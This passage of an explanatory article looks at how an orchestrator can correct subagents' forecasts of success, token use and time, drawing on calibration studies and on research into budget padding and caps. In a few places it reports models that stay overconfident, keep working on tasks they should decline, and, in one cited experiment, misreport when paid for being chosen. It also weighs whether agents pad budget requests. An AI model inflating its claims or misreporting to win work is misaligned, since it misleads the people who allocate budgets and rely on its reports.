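| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

On TBLite, the easier of the two benchmarks, these figures imply average forecasts of about 86%, 77% and 80%. An orchestrator that compared the forecasts directly would rate Qwen3.5-9B above Tmax-9B, although Qwen3.5-9B succeeds less often. On one task that involved securing a network connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

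### When failure costs money

A forecast is useful only if it changes what someone does. In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine contracts, each to write a short program. The model could decline at no cost. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct program and lost $1 for an incorrect one. Each offer, decision and result stayed in its context, and the researchers instructed it to learn from its failures. They chose tasks so that the model could complete half of them, and ran 512 such series. Accepting every contract or accepting at random would earn nothing on average. A perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract offered.

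The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of its offers by the fifth contract. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and earned roughly nothing. Claude Opus 4 did worse than any of the Sonnet models, so more capable models did not always learn more from failure. All the models still predicted success on more than half of the tasks, even after failing half of the tasks they had seen.

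Sonnet 3.5 improved mostly by declining contracts more often. It could already tell good prospects from bad ones to some extent, and it got no better at this. That ability was of no use while it accepted nearly every contract, but once it became more selective, it could decline the ones it rated lowest.

Barkan and colleagues also found that the models' decisions made sense given their forecasts. The models accepted a contract when their stated chance of success was above a fairly consistent threshold and declined when it was below, and they were somewhat risk-averse. The decisions were poor because the forecasts were too high. This suggests that an orchestrator can correct subagents' forecasts and make the decision itself, without needing to teach them to decide better. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning for this experiment to stop them from solving a task before forecasting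 it, so models that reason first may behave differently.

Subagents do not reliably decline impossible work either. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should carry out and one it should decline. No model's paired score was above 60%. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents often kept working on tasks when they lacked a necessary tool. Depending on the model, working until the task failed used 2.3 to 5 times as many tokens as stopping early.

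### Recalibrating from past outcomes

An orchestrator can correct a subagent's forecasts using a record of past forecasts and their outcomes. The outcomes have to come from a test or some other check, because a subagent's completion reports may be wrong in the same direction as its forecasts. The simplest correction groups past forecasts into bands and replaces each new forecast with the success rate in its band. If 35% of the tasks forecast at 70% to 80% succeeded, a new forecast of 75% becomes 35%.

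Bands need a lot of data. At a 35% success rate, the margin of error is about plus or minus 21 points with 20 outcomes and 9 points with 100. Platt scaling needs less data because it fits one curve, with two parameters *a* and *b*, to the whole record. It converts a forecast *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), multiplies by *a*, adds *b*, and converts the result back to a probability. Suppose the best fit is *a* = 0.86 and *b* = −1.51. A forecast of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, which become −0.32, or 42%. A forecast of 66% becomes 28%.

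Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary reviews, which cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. This measure sorts forecasts into groups and averages the gap between the mean forecast and the success rate in each group, weighted by group size. Bug hunting cost more than twice as much as an ordinary review and reduced the error only to 0.30.

The AUROC was still about 0.58 despite the error of only 0.01, because rescaling with a positive *a* keeps the forecasts in the same order. When forecasts separate successes from failures this poorly, calibrating them well means moving nearly all of them close to the average success rate of 35%. King and colleagues found a similar case without any rescaling. One method they tested, based on how well a second model could predict the agent's last action, had a calibration error of only 0.10 on programming tasks.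 Its forecasts clustered around 69%, close to the actual success rate of 73%, but its AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

The raw forecasts were less accurate than a constant forecast, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. Someone who ignored every subagent and forecast GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate, 35%, for each of its tasks would score 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23. The model's own forecasts scored 0.40 when it reviewed the work and 0.31 when it looked for bugs. Forecasting the success rate every time also beats every method that Kaddour and colleagues tried on Gemini and Claude. An orchestrator needs to know the success rate to do this, so the record of past results matters more than the wording of the question.

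A correction also has to fit the model and the kind of work. Each model Suvarna and colleagues tested was overconfident by nearly the same amount on both benchmarks, so a correction learned on one would have been off by at most three points, on average, on the other. But both benchmarks consist of command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's calibration error was 0.20 on programming and 0.58 on office workflows, so a correction learned on programming would leave it badly overconfident on office workflows. Using one model's correction for another would be even worse, since Qwen3.5-9B needs a correction about three times as large as GLM-5.2's.

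The orchestrator's own decisions can also leave gaps in the record. If it declines every task with a low forecast, it never finds out whether the subagent would have succeeded, and it can't notice when a new version of the model can do those tasks. It can avoid this by attempting a few of them anyway.

### A decision with numbers

Suppose a finished task is worth 100 and an attempt costs 40, whether or not it succeeds. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 40%. The orchestrator has 100 such tasks, and its subagent would complete 35 of them, the same rate as GPT-5.2-Codex. The table gives the result for four sets of forecasts. The first two have an AUROC of 0.58 and the third has 0.85.

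| Forecasts | Values | Tasks attempted | Successes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 80% for 50 tasks, 66% for 50 | 100 | 35 | −500 |
| Rescaled | 42% for 50 tasks, 28% for 50 | 50 | 21 | +100 |
| Well-discriminating | 75% for 40 tasks, 8% for 60 | 40 | 30 | +1,400 |
| Perfect | 100% for 35 tasks, 0% for 65 | 35 | 35 | +2,100 |

The raw forecasts imply a gain of 3,300, but because all of them are above 40%, the orchestrator attempts every task and loses 500. Rescaling prevents the loss, but the orchestrator would do almost as well by declining all 100 tasks. Even the small gain from rescaling is uncertain, because the 42% comes from only 50 tasks. That leaves a margin of about 14 points, so the true rate could easily be below 40%. The rescaled forecasts earn an average of 1 per task, so they aren't worth buying if each costs more than that. The well-discriminating forecasts earn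 14 per task.

Good discrimination doesn't help while the forecasts are inflated. If the third forecaster gave 95% and 60% instead of 75% and 8%, the orchestrator would attempt everything and lose 500, just as with the raw forecasts. Rescaling the forecasts would recover the full 1,400.

Rescaling changes the orchestrator's decisions only if it moves a forecast across the threshold. If an attempt cost 20, the threshold would be 20%, and the orchestrator would attempt all 100 tasks with either the raw or the rescaled forecasts, for a gain of 1,500. The well-discriminating forecasts would still produce a larger gain of 2,200.

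The table assumes that each task gets one attempt. If a task can have several, the orchestrator may also want to know which one to keep, and an AUROC calculated over many tasks can be a misleading measure of how well forecasts identify it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) points out that a forecaster can score well just by giving low forecasts to tasks that usually fail. Suppose one task succeeds in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A forecaster that gives 90% for every attempt at the first and 10% for every attempt at the second has an AUROC of 0.90, but its forecasts don't distinguish successful attempts from failed ones at either task.

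*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) tested a small model trained to give calibrated confidence. From its first step, the model could recognize which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had more trouble telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. Forecasts like these can help an orchestrator decide which tasks to send to a stronger model, but they are a poor guide for choosing between two finished attempts at the same task.

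## Asking what a task will cost

The last example assumed that every attempt costs 40. A real orchestrator learns the cost of an attempt only afterwards, so it needs to forecast cost as well as success. The cost varies even when an agent repeats the same task, which limits how precise any forecast can be.

### How much cost varies

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, measured how much cost varies between runs of the same task. They tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real software projects, and each model attempted every problem four times. On average, the most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. A forecast that is exactly right for one run can therefore be off by a factor of two for the next.

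Token use differed much more between tasks than between runs of the same task, so there is something to forecast. The most expensive problem averaged about 7 million more tokens than the cheapest. Expensive problems also varied more from run to run, so forecasts are least reliable for the tasks where an error would cost the most.

Human judgments of difficulty only weakly predict these differences. Experts had estimated how long a professional developer would need to fix each problem. The rank correlation between their estimates and the tokens used was 0.32 (Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of problems and 0 when they are unrelated). Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

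Token use also depends on the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked about the same by token use on the 230 problems that all of them solved as on the 100 that none solved. Models generally used more tokens on the problems none solved, with an increase of under half a million for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. An orchestrator therefore needs a separate record of token use for each model, including on failed tasks.

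### Forecasts of tokens

Bai and colleagues then had each agent forecast its own token use. The agent could only read the code and run existing tests before estimating its input and output tokens separately. The instructions included one worked example.

The best correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared). For input tokens, which make up most of the cost, the best correlation was 0.38, for Kimi-K2. All eight models tended to underestimate their token use. Their input forecasts were especially low and stayed within a narrow range even when actual use reached millions of tokens.

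The older Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens to forecast a task's cost as to do the task, and the extra tokens did not make their forecasts better. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5's cost 32%.

Bai and colleagues removed the worked example to test whether agents' forecasts were low because they had copied its scale. Most models then stopped following the instructions. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 still gave forecasts, but these were even further below actual use, and their correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21. The example had improved the forecasts, so an orchestrator that asks for them should probably include one.

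### Forecasts during the work

An agent might forecast better once it has started. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require document searches, software problems, and a simulated warehouse where the agent manages money, time and storage space. They recorded complete runs, then showed each model its own runs up to a given turn and asked how much more it would need to finish. The model could answer with a range or declare the task impossible.

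When the ranges missed, they were more often too low than too high, in all 20 combinations of model and setting and at every stage of the work. In successful runs on software problems, the share of ranges that contained the actual remaining cost varied from 6.5% for Qwen3-235B to 44% for GPT-5.2 Instant. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the most software problems, but only 30% of its ranges were right.

The models were also slow to recognize failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. This rate dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

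Even so, the models' warnings were useful. Lin and colleagues calculated what would have happened if an orchestrator had stopped each run the first time the model called the task impossible.

| Model | Failed runs stopped early | Tokens saved on failed runs | False alarms during successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 124 of 215 | 64% | 6.6% of forecasts |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 of 221 | 56% | 2.8% |
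| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 101 of 183 | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 140 of 306 | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62 of 169 | 28% | 2.2% |

Stopping early would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings are large even though the models recognize failure so late, because a single warning is enough to stop a run and a long run gives the model many chances to issue one. The rule saved almost nothing on the document searches because they were so short.

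### Forecasts of time

Agents make the opposite mistake when they predict how long a task will take. For AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. In separate sessions, the agents did the tasks with no time limit or instruction about how long to work.

| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median actual time | Typical miss | Average bias |
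|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.8 times | 3 times too high |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.9 times | 1.4 times too high |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 2.6 times | 1.3 times too high |

The agents forecast longer times for longer tasks. When one task took ten times as long as another, Sol's and Fable's forecasts were typically about eight times as long, and Astra's about thirteen times. Sol's main problem was that it consistently overestimated, which an orchestrator can correct by dividing its forecasts by three. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, this would reduce Sol's typical error from a factor of 3.8 to about 2.6. A similar correction would barely help Fable, whose errors are mostly scatter.

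### Why tokens come out low and time comes out high

The most likely explanation for the time forecasts is that models have read a great deal about how long people take and can't directly observe their own speed. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) makes this argument from tasks that took 1 to 90 seconds. GPT-5's median forecast was 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times too long. A model can't work out how long a task will take from the task alone, because the same 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-center processor and 20 on a consumer one.

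GPT-5 also seemed to estimate time from how hard a task looked. Garikaparthi gave it 11 pairs of tasks in which the one labeled harder finished sooner, and it correctly identified the slower task in only two.

The same time forecast can be accurate for one agent and far too high for another. In an early AgentTime study, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had to rebuild existing programs from scratch, and both usually forecast that the work would take roughly an hour and a half. Opus took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked accurate, but GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too high. Letting later models read the documentation or try out the program before forecasting didn't consistently improve their forecasts.

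However, agents don't simply report how long a person would take. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked how long a skilled professional would need, Fable 5's answers were about four times as long as its forecasts for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. The agents' forecasts for themselves seem to reflect that they are faster than people, but to understate the difference. Two small open models in Garikaparthi's experiment tended to underestimate their times instead, with median forecasts of 55% and 78% of the actual time, although one of them forecast too much time for easy tasks and too little for hard ones. Their forecasts were almost unrelated to how long each task took, so these lower figures are not evidence that the models were any better at predicting their own speed.

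Agents probably underestimate their token use for several reasons. One is that an agent resends its context at every step, which is why subagent B used 290,000 input tokens although its context never held more than 25,000. An agent that adds up the files it expects to read will get a number closer to 25,000. This would explain why input forecasts were especially low in Bai and colleagues' study. It can't explain why output forecasts were low too, or why Lin and colleagues found the same bias when they counted only new tokens at each turn.

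Agents also fail to anticipate extra work. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent answered a question about a long document in its first call to the model, using about 131,000 tokens. It then tried to save the answer under a file name that already existed. Fixing this and checking the result took five more calls, each of which sent the document again, bringing the total to 787,465 tokens. In another run, an agent repairing code used 38% of its tokens after its fix first passed a check, as it inspected the change, prepared files and submitted them.

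Overconfidence about success may also lead agents to underestimate cost. Failed attempts tend to cost more, so an agent that expects to succeed will leave that extra cost out of its forecast.

Unexpected work and failed attempts take time as well as tokens, so they should also lead agents to underestimate time. If these explanations are right, the habit of thinking in human durations must have a larger effect on time forecasts. None of these studies asked the same agent to forecast both time and tokens for the same tasks, so differences between the models and tasks may explain part of the contrast.

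### Whether either error looks like padding

The token forecasts can't be padding, because they are too low. Agents in these experiments also couldn't win work by forecasting too little, because their forecasts didn't affect which tasks they got or how large their budgets were. Lin and colleagues asked about runs they had already recorded, so the answers couldn't change the outcome.

The time forecasts were too long, but they look more like a shared guess than deliberate padding. Sol, Astra and Fable all had a median forecast of 15 minutes despite working at different speeds, and they had nothing to gain from padding because the runs that followed had no time limit. Sol's forecasts were consistently three times the actual time, which would look like a deliberate safety margin if Sol were the only agent tested.

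Both errors therefore look more like ignorance than strategy. But agents might forecast differently if a higher forecast got them a larger budget. To find out, an experimenter would have to ask for the same forecasts with and without a budget that depended on the answer.

### Predicting cost from outside

An orchestrator can also forecast cost without asking the subagent. TokenCast, a statistical model trained on logs of past runs, makes its first forecast from the task description before work starts. Once the work is under way, it also uses the current run's log, including the size of the latest request, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list and how many calls have gone by without progress.

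It also counts repeated input. If one stretch of work adds *g* tokens to the context and *n* more calls follow, it adds *n* × *g* input tokens to the forecast.

Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with asking the agent for its own forecast, using 11,712 runs by six models on four sets of tasks. The table shows the average error for GPT-5.4 on software problems. These runs used an average of 476,000 tokens, and for forecasts made during the work, an average of 286,000 tokens were still to be used.

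| Method | Error before the work | Error during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Median of past tasks | 179,000 tokens | 130,000 tokens |
| Asking the agent | 152,000 | 126,000 |
| TokenCast | 144,000 | 80,000 |

Before the work began, the agent's own estimates were about as accurate as TokenCast's. The agent was more accurate in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and task set, and TokenCast in the other 11. During the work, TokenCast was more accurate in all 24. GPT-5.4's estimates partway through a task were hardly better than the median of past tasks.

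Ouyang and colleagues also asked for ranges that should contain the actual cost 90% of the time. Among the ranges produced before the work started, the agents' contained the actual cost 53% of the time and TokenCast's 82%. TokenCast's ranges were about twice as wide. The researchers had also adjusted them using past results but left the agents' ranges unadjusted, so part of TokenCast's advantage came from a correction that an orchestrator could apply to a subagent's ranges too.

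The two methods differ most in the resources they use. All of TokenCast's forecasts for a run took about 33 milliseconds and used no language-model tokens. To compare the methods as budget controls, the researchers replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs and stopped each one when the tokens it had used plus those it was forecast to still need exceeded a budget. With TokenCast, this used 21.3% fewer tokens on average than letting runs continue until they hit the same budget, and just as many runs reached their end. The savings ranged from 35% with the tightest budget to 8% with the loosest. A run that reached its end had not necessarily solved its problem, so these figures don't show how many problems were solved within the budget.

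Asking the agent for a forecast after every call raised total token use by 5% to 76%, depending on the budget, compared with no forecasts. On average, the questions used 166,000 tokens per run, while the work itself used 134,000. The savings that Lin and colleagues calculated leave out the tokens used by asking at every turn. An orchestrator that wants such warnings should ask only occasionally, or only when a run has already used more than expected.

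But TokenCast needs records of similar work. On a type of task missing from its training data, its error in predicting the remaining cost was 1.47 times as large as the agents' own. That ratio fell to 0.91 after training on 10 tasks of the new type, and to 0.85 after 20. Adapting to a new model was harder. With up to 20 of the new model's tasks, TokenCast still predicted the remaining output tokens no better than the median of that model's past tasks did. So a subagent's forecast is most useful when the model or type of work is new, and the orchestrator needs it less as records accumulate.

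Simple arithmetic can sometimes replace a trained predictor. In the warehouse simulation, Lin and colleagues multiplied the average amount used per turn so far by the number of turns left. For money, this was often as accurate as asking the models, but the models were usually better at predicting how much storage space they would use.

### Correcting a forecast

An orchestrator that does ask can use its meter to correct the answers. For each past task, it divides the actual cost by the forecast. Suppose subagent A, which rewrites the online shop's checkout code, has done 19 similar tasks, and the ratios from lowest to highest are:

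0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.5, 6.0

A has now forecast 90,000 tokens. The orchestrator can multiply this by different ratios for different purposes.

| Purpose | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low | 1.4, the median | 126,000 tokens |
| An average to use when adding up many tasks | 1.8, the mean | 162,000 tokens |
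| A limit that is enough nine times in ten | 3.5, the 18th of 19 | 315,000 tokens |

The median and the mean differ because a few tasks use far more tokens than expected. If the orchestrator budgeted 126,000 tokens for each of many such tasks, it would run out, even though half of them would use fewer.

The 18th ratio gives the 90% limit because 19 ratios divide the number line into 20 intervals, including those below the lowest ratio and above the highest. If the new task resembles the old ones, its ratio is equally likely to fall in any interval, and 18 of the 20 lie below the 18th ratio, 3.5. With fewer than nine past tasks, even the highest ratio would not give a 90% limit.

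The corrected estimate is 126,000 tokens, so the orchestrator would need to reserve another 189,000 to reach the limit, but its budget for the whole job is only 200,000. Even if A received all of it, that would be enough only 75% to 80% of the time. The estimate shows before work starts that the orchestrator needs a larger budget, a smaller task or a cheaper model, or has to accept a substantial risk of running out. If it set a separate 90% limit for each of its three subagents and their token use was independent, all three would stay within their limits only 73% of the time.

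The method also works for time, where the ratios are often below 1. If Sol's median ratio were about a third, a 15-minute forecast would become about 5 minutes.

The orchestrator should also check whether the forecasts help. In this example, the 90% limit is 2.5 times the median estimate. If the 18th-lowest actual cost among the same 19 tasks were only twice the median cost, the orchestrator would get a tighter limit by ignoring A's forecasts and using the past costs directly.

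The meter shows only what a stopped run used before it stopped. Suppose the orchestrator had stopped the task that used the most at 3.0 times its forecast, but finishing it would have taken 6.0 times. Recording the ratio as 3.0 would lower the 18th ratio from 3.5 to 3.0 and make the new limit too low. The orchestrator should rank a stopped run's ratio above those of all finished runs, which keeps the limit at 315,000.

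A run that reaches its limit may not be worth extending. When Bai and colleagues compared the four runs of each problem, accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then leveled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files over and over. If A reaches 315,000 tokens and its log shows the same repetition, the orchestrator may do better to start a new attempt than to extend the old one.

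## Setting budgets when requests may be padded

Agents' token forecasts tend to be too low, so an orchestrator could do harm by assuming that requests are too high and cutting them, as budget offices in firms and governments often do. Subagent A forecast 90,000 tokens for the checkout code, while its record pointed to about 126,000. Cutting its request by a fifth, to 72,000, would increase the shortfall. The research on padding is still useful because it shows what leads people to pad, and an orchestrator could accidentally create some of the same conditions.

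### Why departments ask for more than they need

The economist William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the head of a government bureau gains from a larger budget because salary, staff and influence tend to grow with it. The legislature that funds the bureau knows less than the bureau does about what its services cost, so it can't easily tell how much of a request is necessary.

Managers in firms have a further reason to pad if their superiors judge them against the budget, because a generous budget is easier to meet. *The Effects of Reputation and Ethics on Budgetary Slack* (Stevens, 2002) draws on two early studies of the problem, by Schiff and Lewin (1970) and Onsi (1973). Letting managers help set their budgets can bring out what they know, but it also lets them build in slack, which raises costs and lowers profits. The economist Michael Jensen took a harsher view, describing such budgeting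 as a game that "encourages managers to lie and cheat" (quoted in Douthit and Stevens, 2015, *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals*). In a 2003 paper he blamed bonuses that depend on a target, and proposed paying people for results by a formula with no target.

Some slack is useful, though. Stevens cites research in which slack absorbed unexpected costs, and other research in which superiors tolerated it to encourage innovation. A large request therefore isn't proof of padding. A's 90% limit of 315,000 tokens is far above its median estimate of 126,000, and the difference is a reserve for unexpected work.

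Unlike a manager, who can turn surplus money into an easier year or a bigger bonus, a subagent can't keep tokens after it finishes. It can gain from a surplus only by using it during the task.

### How much people pad when padding pays

In a typical laboratory test, participants propose the budgets against which the experimenter will judge their work on a simple production task. Stevens reviews several of these tests. Young (1985) found that risk aversion was an important cause of padding. When he disclosed participants' abilities to their superiors, they reported more social pressure to be truthful, and those who reported more pressure padded less. In an experiment by Waller (1988), participants would have earned the most by setting a budget of zero, but on average they set it at 80% of what they expected to produce.

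Stevens thought social pressure or lack of practice might explain such restraint, so he had 52 students translate numbers into letters on a computer for five rounds. Each round paid $1.35, plus 5 cents for every unit above the budget the student had proposed. A student who could produce 20 units would earn $2.35 by proposing a budget of zero but only $1.35 by proposing 20. Slack was higher than in earlier experiments but still well below the maximum. Students worried less about their reputations when the manager had less information about them, but their ethical concerns stayed about the same.

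Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001), in *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, had participants report production costs under a contract that relied on their honesty and paid them more for reporting higher costs. Many gave up money to report honestly or to exaggerate less than they could have. A different contract cancelled production if the reported cost was above a limit. Cardinaels (2016), in *Earnings benchmarks, information systems, and their impact on the degree of honesty*, notes that 34 of 138 participants whose costs were above the limit gave up money for the firm's benefit by understating them so that production could go ahead.

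People show similar restraint outside budgeting. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2012) let people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. The researchers estimated that 39% were fully honest and about 20% lied as much as possible.

The wording of a budget request can affect how much people pad it. Douthit and Stevens compared subordinates who had to state a project's cost as a fact with others who only proposed how to divide the profit. Even when the superior could reject the proposal, those who had to state the cost padded much less if they didn't know how much the superior would earn. When they did know, the effect was only marginally significant, perhaps because they were thinking about a fair split.

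Checks on padding can also backfire. Cardinaels tested a system that narrowed the range of plausible costs, so that a report above the range looked suspicious. It made reports more honest when the report could not change whether the firm made a profit or a loss. But when the report did decide this, the system made people less honest. Many had been reporting truthfully or even understating their costs to keep the firm profitable, and with the system they began to pad by amounts too small for it to detect. An orchestrator's record of past costs also provides a plausible range, and an agent with a reason to pad could ask for the top of it.

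All of these experiments tested people, and an orchestrator can't assume that its subagents will be as reluctant to misreport. In Arghal and colleagues' experiment, the model that earned a fee for being chosen misreported often but not always, as the human participants did. An orchestrator could ask "how many tokens will this take?" instead of "how many tokens do you want?" This takes no extra work, but the human results are only weak evidence that it would help.

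### Budgets that expire

Waste can also begin after a planner has approved a reasonable request. US federal agencies must commit most of their discretionary money by the end of September or lose it. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) studied 14.6 million purchases from 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. They found that agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week during the rest of it.

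The study also used quality scores for 686 large information technology projects. The scores combined officials' assessments with data on cost and delays. About 26% of the projects that began in the last week of the fiscal year received one of the two lowest scores, compared with 3% of those that began earlier, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Use it or lose it* (2017).

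Liebman and Mahoney explain this without assuming that anyone inflated a request. An agency doesn't know early in the year what it will need later, so it holds some money back. If no urgent need comes up, it spends the reserve on whatever is available, because money returned to the Treasury is worth nothing to the agency. Returning money may even hurt the agency if Congress takes it as a sign that the agency needs less.

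The Department of Justice can carry unused technology money into the next year. It spent 3.4% of that money in the last week of the year, compared with 9.3% of its other purchasing money, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Use-It-or-Lose-It Budget Rules* (2014). The quality of its technology projects didn't drop at the end of the year, although this evidence comes from one department and few contracts. Liebman and Mahoney estimated that letting agencies carry money over could be worth as much as 13% of their budgets, and that a three-month grace period would achieve almost three quarters of the gain. But if Congress cut each agency's next budget by the amount it carried over, agencies would have no reason to save.

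An orchestrator's ability to see and reclaim unused tokens doesn't by itself prevent this kind of waste. The Treasury also reclaims unused money, which is why agencies hurry to spend it. Unlike an agency, though, a subagent may have no use for leftover tokens. If B stops when it has converted the order records, its remaining tokens go back to the orchestrator. But if its training has disposed it to keep checking its work for as long as it can, it will use them up, leaving nothing to reclaim.

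### The best single cap

A planner that can't trust requests can set a cap, approving any request up to a fixed amount and refusing anything higher. Douthit and Stevens use a model by Antle and Eppen (1985) that shows what the planner loses by doing this. In the model, only the agent knows what a task will cost, and it keeps any money it doesn't need.

Suppose the task is worth 100 and its cost is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100. If the planner knew the cost, it would approve exactly that amount and gain 50 on average. If it instead approves every request up to 100, a purely self-interested agent always asks for 100, and the planner gains nothing.

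With a cap of *k*, the agent asks for *k* whenever the cost is below *k*. This happens with probability *k*/100, and the planner then gains 100 − *k*. Its average gain is *k*(100 − *k*)/100, which is highest when *k* is 50.

With that cap, half of the tasks go ahead and the planner gains 50 on each, an average of 25 over all tasks. The tasks that go ahead cost 25 on average, so the agent keeps an average of 25 on each as slack, or 12.5 over all tasks. The other half cost 75 on average and would still have been worth doing, so refusing them loses another 12.5 over all tasks. The planner gets only half of the possible gain. It refuses worthwhile tasks because a higher cap would raise what it pays for every task.

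An orchestrator can usually do better, because it gets back the tokens a subagent doesn't use. Suppose the subagent uses up a share *s* of its leftover tokens. Tasks that go ahead cost *k*/2 on average and leave *k*/2 over, so they use (1 + *s*)*k*/2 tokens. The orchestrator's average gain is (*k*/100) × (100 − (1 + *s*)*k*/2). The best cap is 100/(1 + *s*), which gives an average gain of half the cap.

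| Share of leftover tokens the subagent uses up | Best cap | Orchestrator's gain | Lost to slack | Lost on refused tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| Half | 67 | 33.3 | 11.1 | 5.6 |
| One fifth | 83 | 41.7 | 6.9 | 1.4 |
| None | 100 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The same formula applies to the original model when only some agents are honest. If half of the agents ask for exactly what they need and the other half ask for as much as the cap allows, the best cap is again 67. The larger the share of honest agents, the more value is lost when a tight cap rules out worthwhile tasks.

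The model also assumes that the agent covers any cost above what it receives. In Evans and colleagues' study, participants who understated their costs paid the difference from their own wages. A subagent has no tokens of its own, so if it asks for 50 to get a task approved and the task needs 60, the orchestrator must either supply the extra 10 or accept an unfinished task.

The assumption that the agent knows the cost is even less realistic for subagents. If neither side knows it and the orchestrator stops every run that reaches 50, half of the runs finish, at an average cost of 25, for a gain of 75 each. The other half use 50 and produce nothing. The average gain is 12.5, compared with 50 if the orchestrator had let every run finish. So a cap that is ideal against padding would lose three quarters of the possible gain if the agent doesn't know the cost either. No task in this example costs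 more than it is worth, but real tasks sometimes do, so an orchestrator still needs a limit. It should base that limit on past costs, not on a suspicion that subagents are padding.

### The Soviet bonus

A cap makes little use of what the agent knows. In 1971 the Soviet Union introduced a bonus scheme meant to get enterprises to reveal their real capacity. *The new Soviet incentive model*, a 1976 paper by the economist Martin Weitzman, shows how an enterprise would respond.

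Under the old system, planners set a production target and paid a bonus for meeting it, so managers had a reason to understate their capacity. Removing the target, as Jensen later proposed, would remove that reason. But Weitzman argued that planners need targets for coordination, because one factory's output is often another's raw material. An orchestrator has a similar need, because it has to divide its tokens before it knows how many each part of the job will use.

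The new scheme let the enterprise choose its own target. The enterprise earned *b* for each unit it promised and *a* for each unit above the promise, and it lost *c* for each unit below. The scheme works only if *a* is less than *b* and *b* is less than *c*. Soviet guidelines set *a* at least 30% below *b* and *c* at least 30% above *b*.

If *a* = 7, *b* = 10 and *c* = 13, a factory that knows it will produce 100 units does best by promising 100, which earns it 1,000. If it promises 90, it earns 900 plus 70 for the ten extra units, or 970. If it promises 110, it earns 1,100 minus 130 for the shortfall, also 970.

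Now suppose the factory is unsure how much it will produce, and consider the effect of promising one more unit. If output turns out to be above the promise, the extra promised unit earns *b* instead of *a*, a gain of *b* − *a*. If output falls short, the factory earns *b* for the promise but loses *c* for missing it, a net loss of *c* − *b*. Let *F* be the probability of falling short. The factory should keep raising its promise until the expected gain and loss are equal:

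(1 − *F*)(*b* − *a*) = *F*(*c* − *b*)

Solving for *F* gives:

*F* = (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*)

So the factory promises the amount that it has this probability of missing, which is a quantile of its output. With rates of 7, 10 and 13, the probability is 3/6, so the factory promises its median output. A higher penalty *c* makes it promise less. The planner doesn't need to know the factory's prospects, because the rates alone determine which quantile the factory promises.

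Weitzman suggested using the same scheme for costs, for example when a government pays a firm to build an experimental reactor. With the signs reversed, a subagent loses *b* points for each token it forecasts, gets back *a* points for each token it doesn't use, and loses *c* points for each token over the forecast. Its best forecast is the number of tokens it has a (*b* − *a*)/(*c* − *a*) chance of exceeding. If A's beliefs about its costs matched its record, setting *a*, *b* and *c* to 7, 10 and 13 would make it forecast 126,000 tokens. Setting them to 0.5, 1 and 5.5 would reduce that chance to 10%, so A would forecast 315,000.

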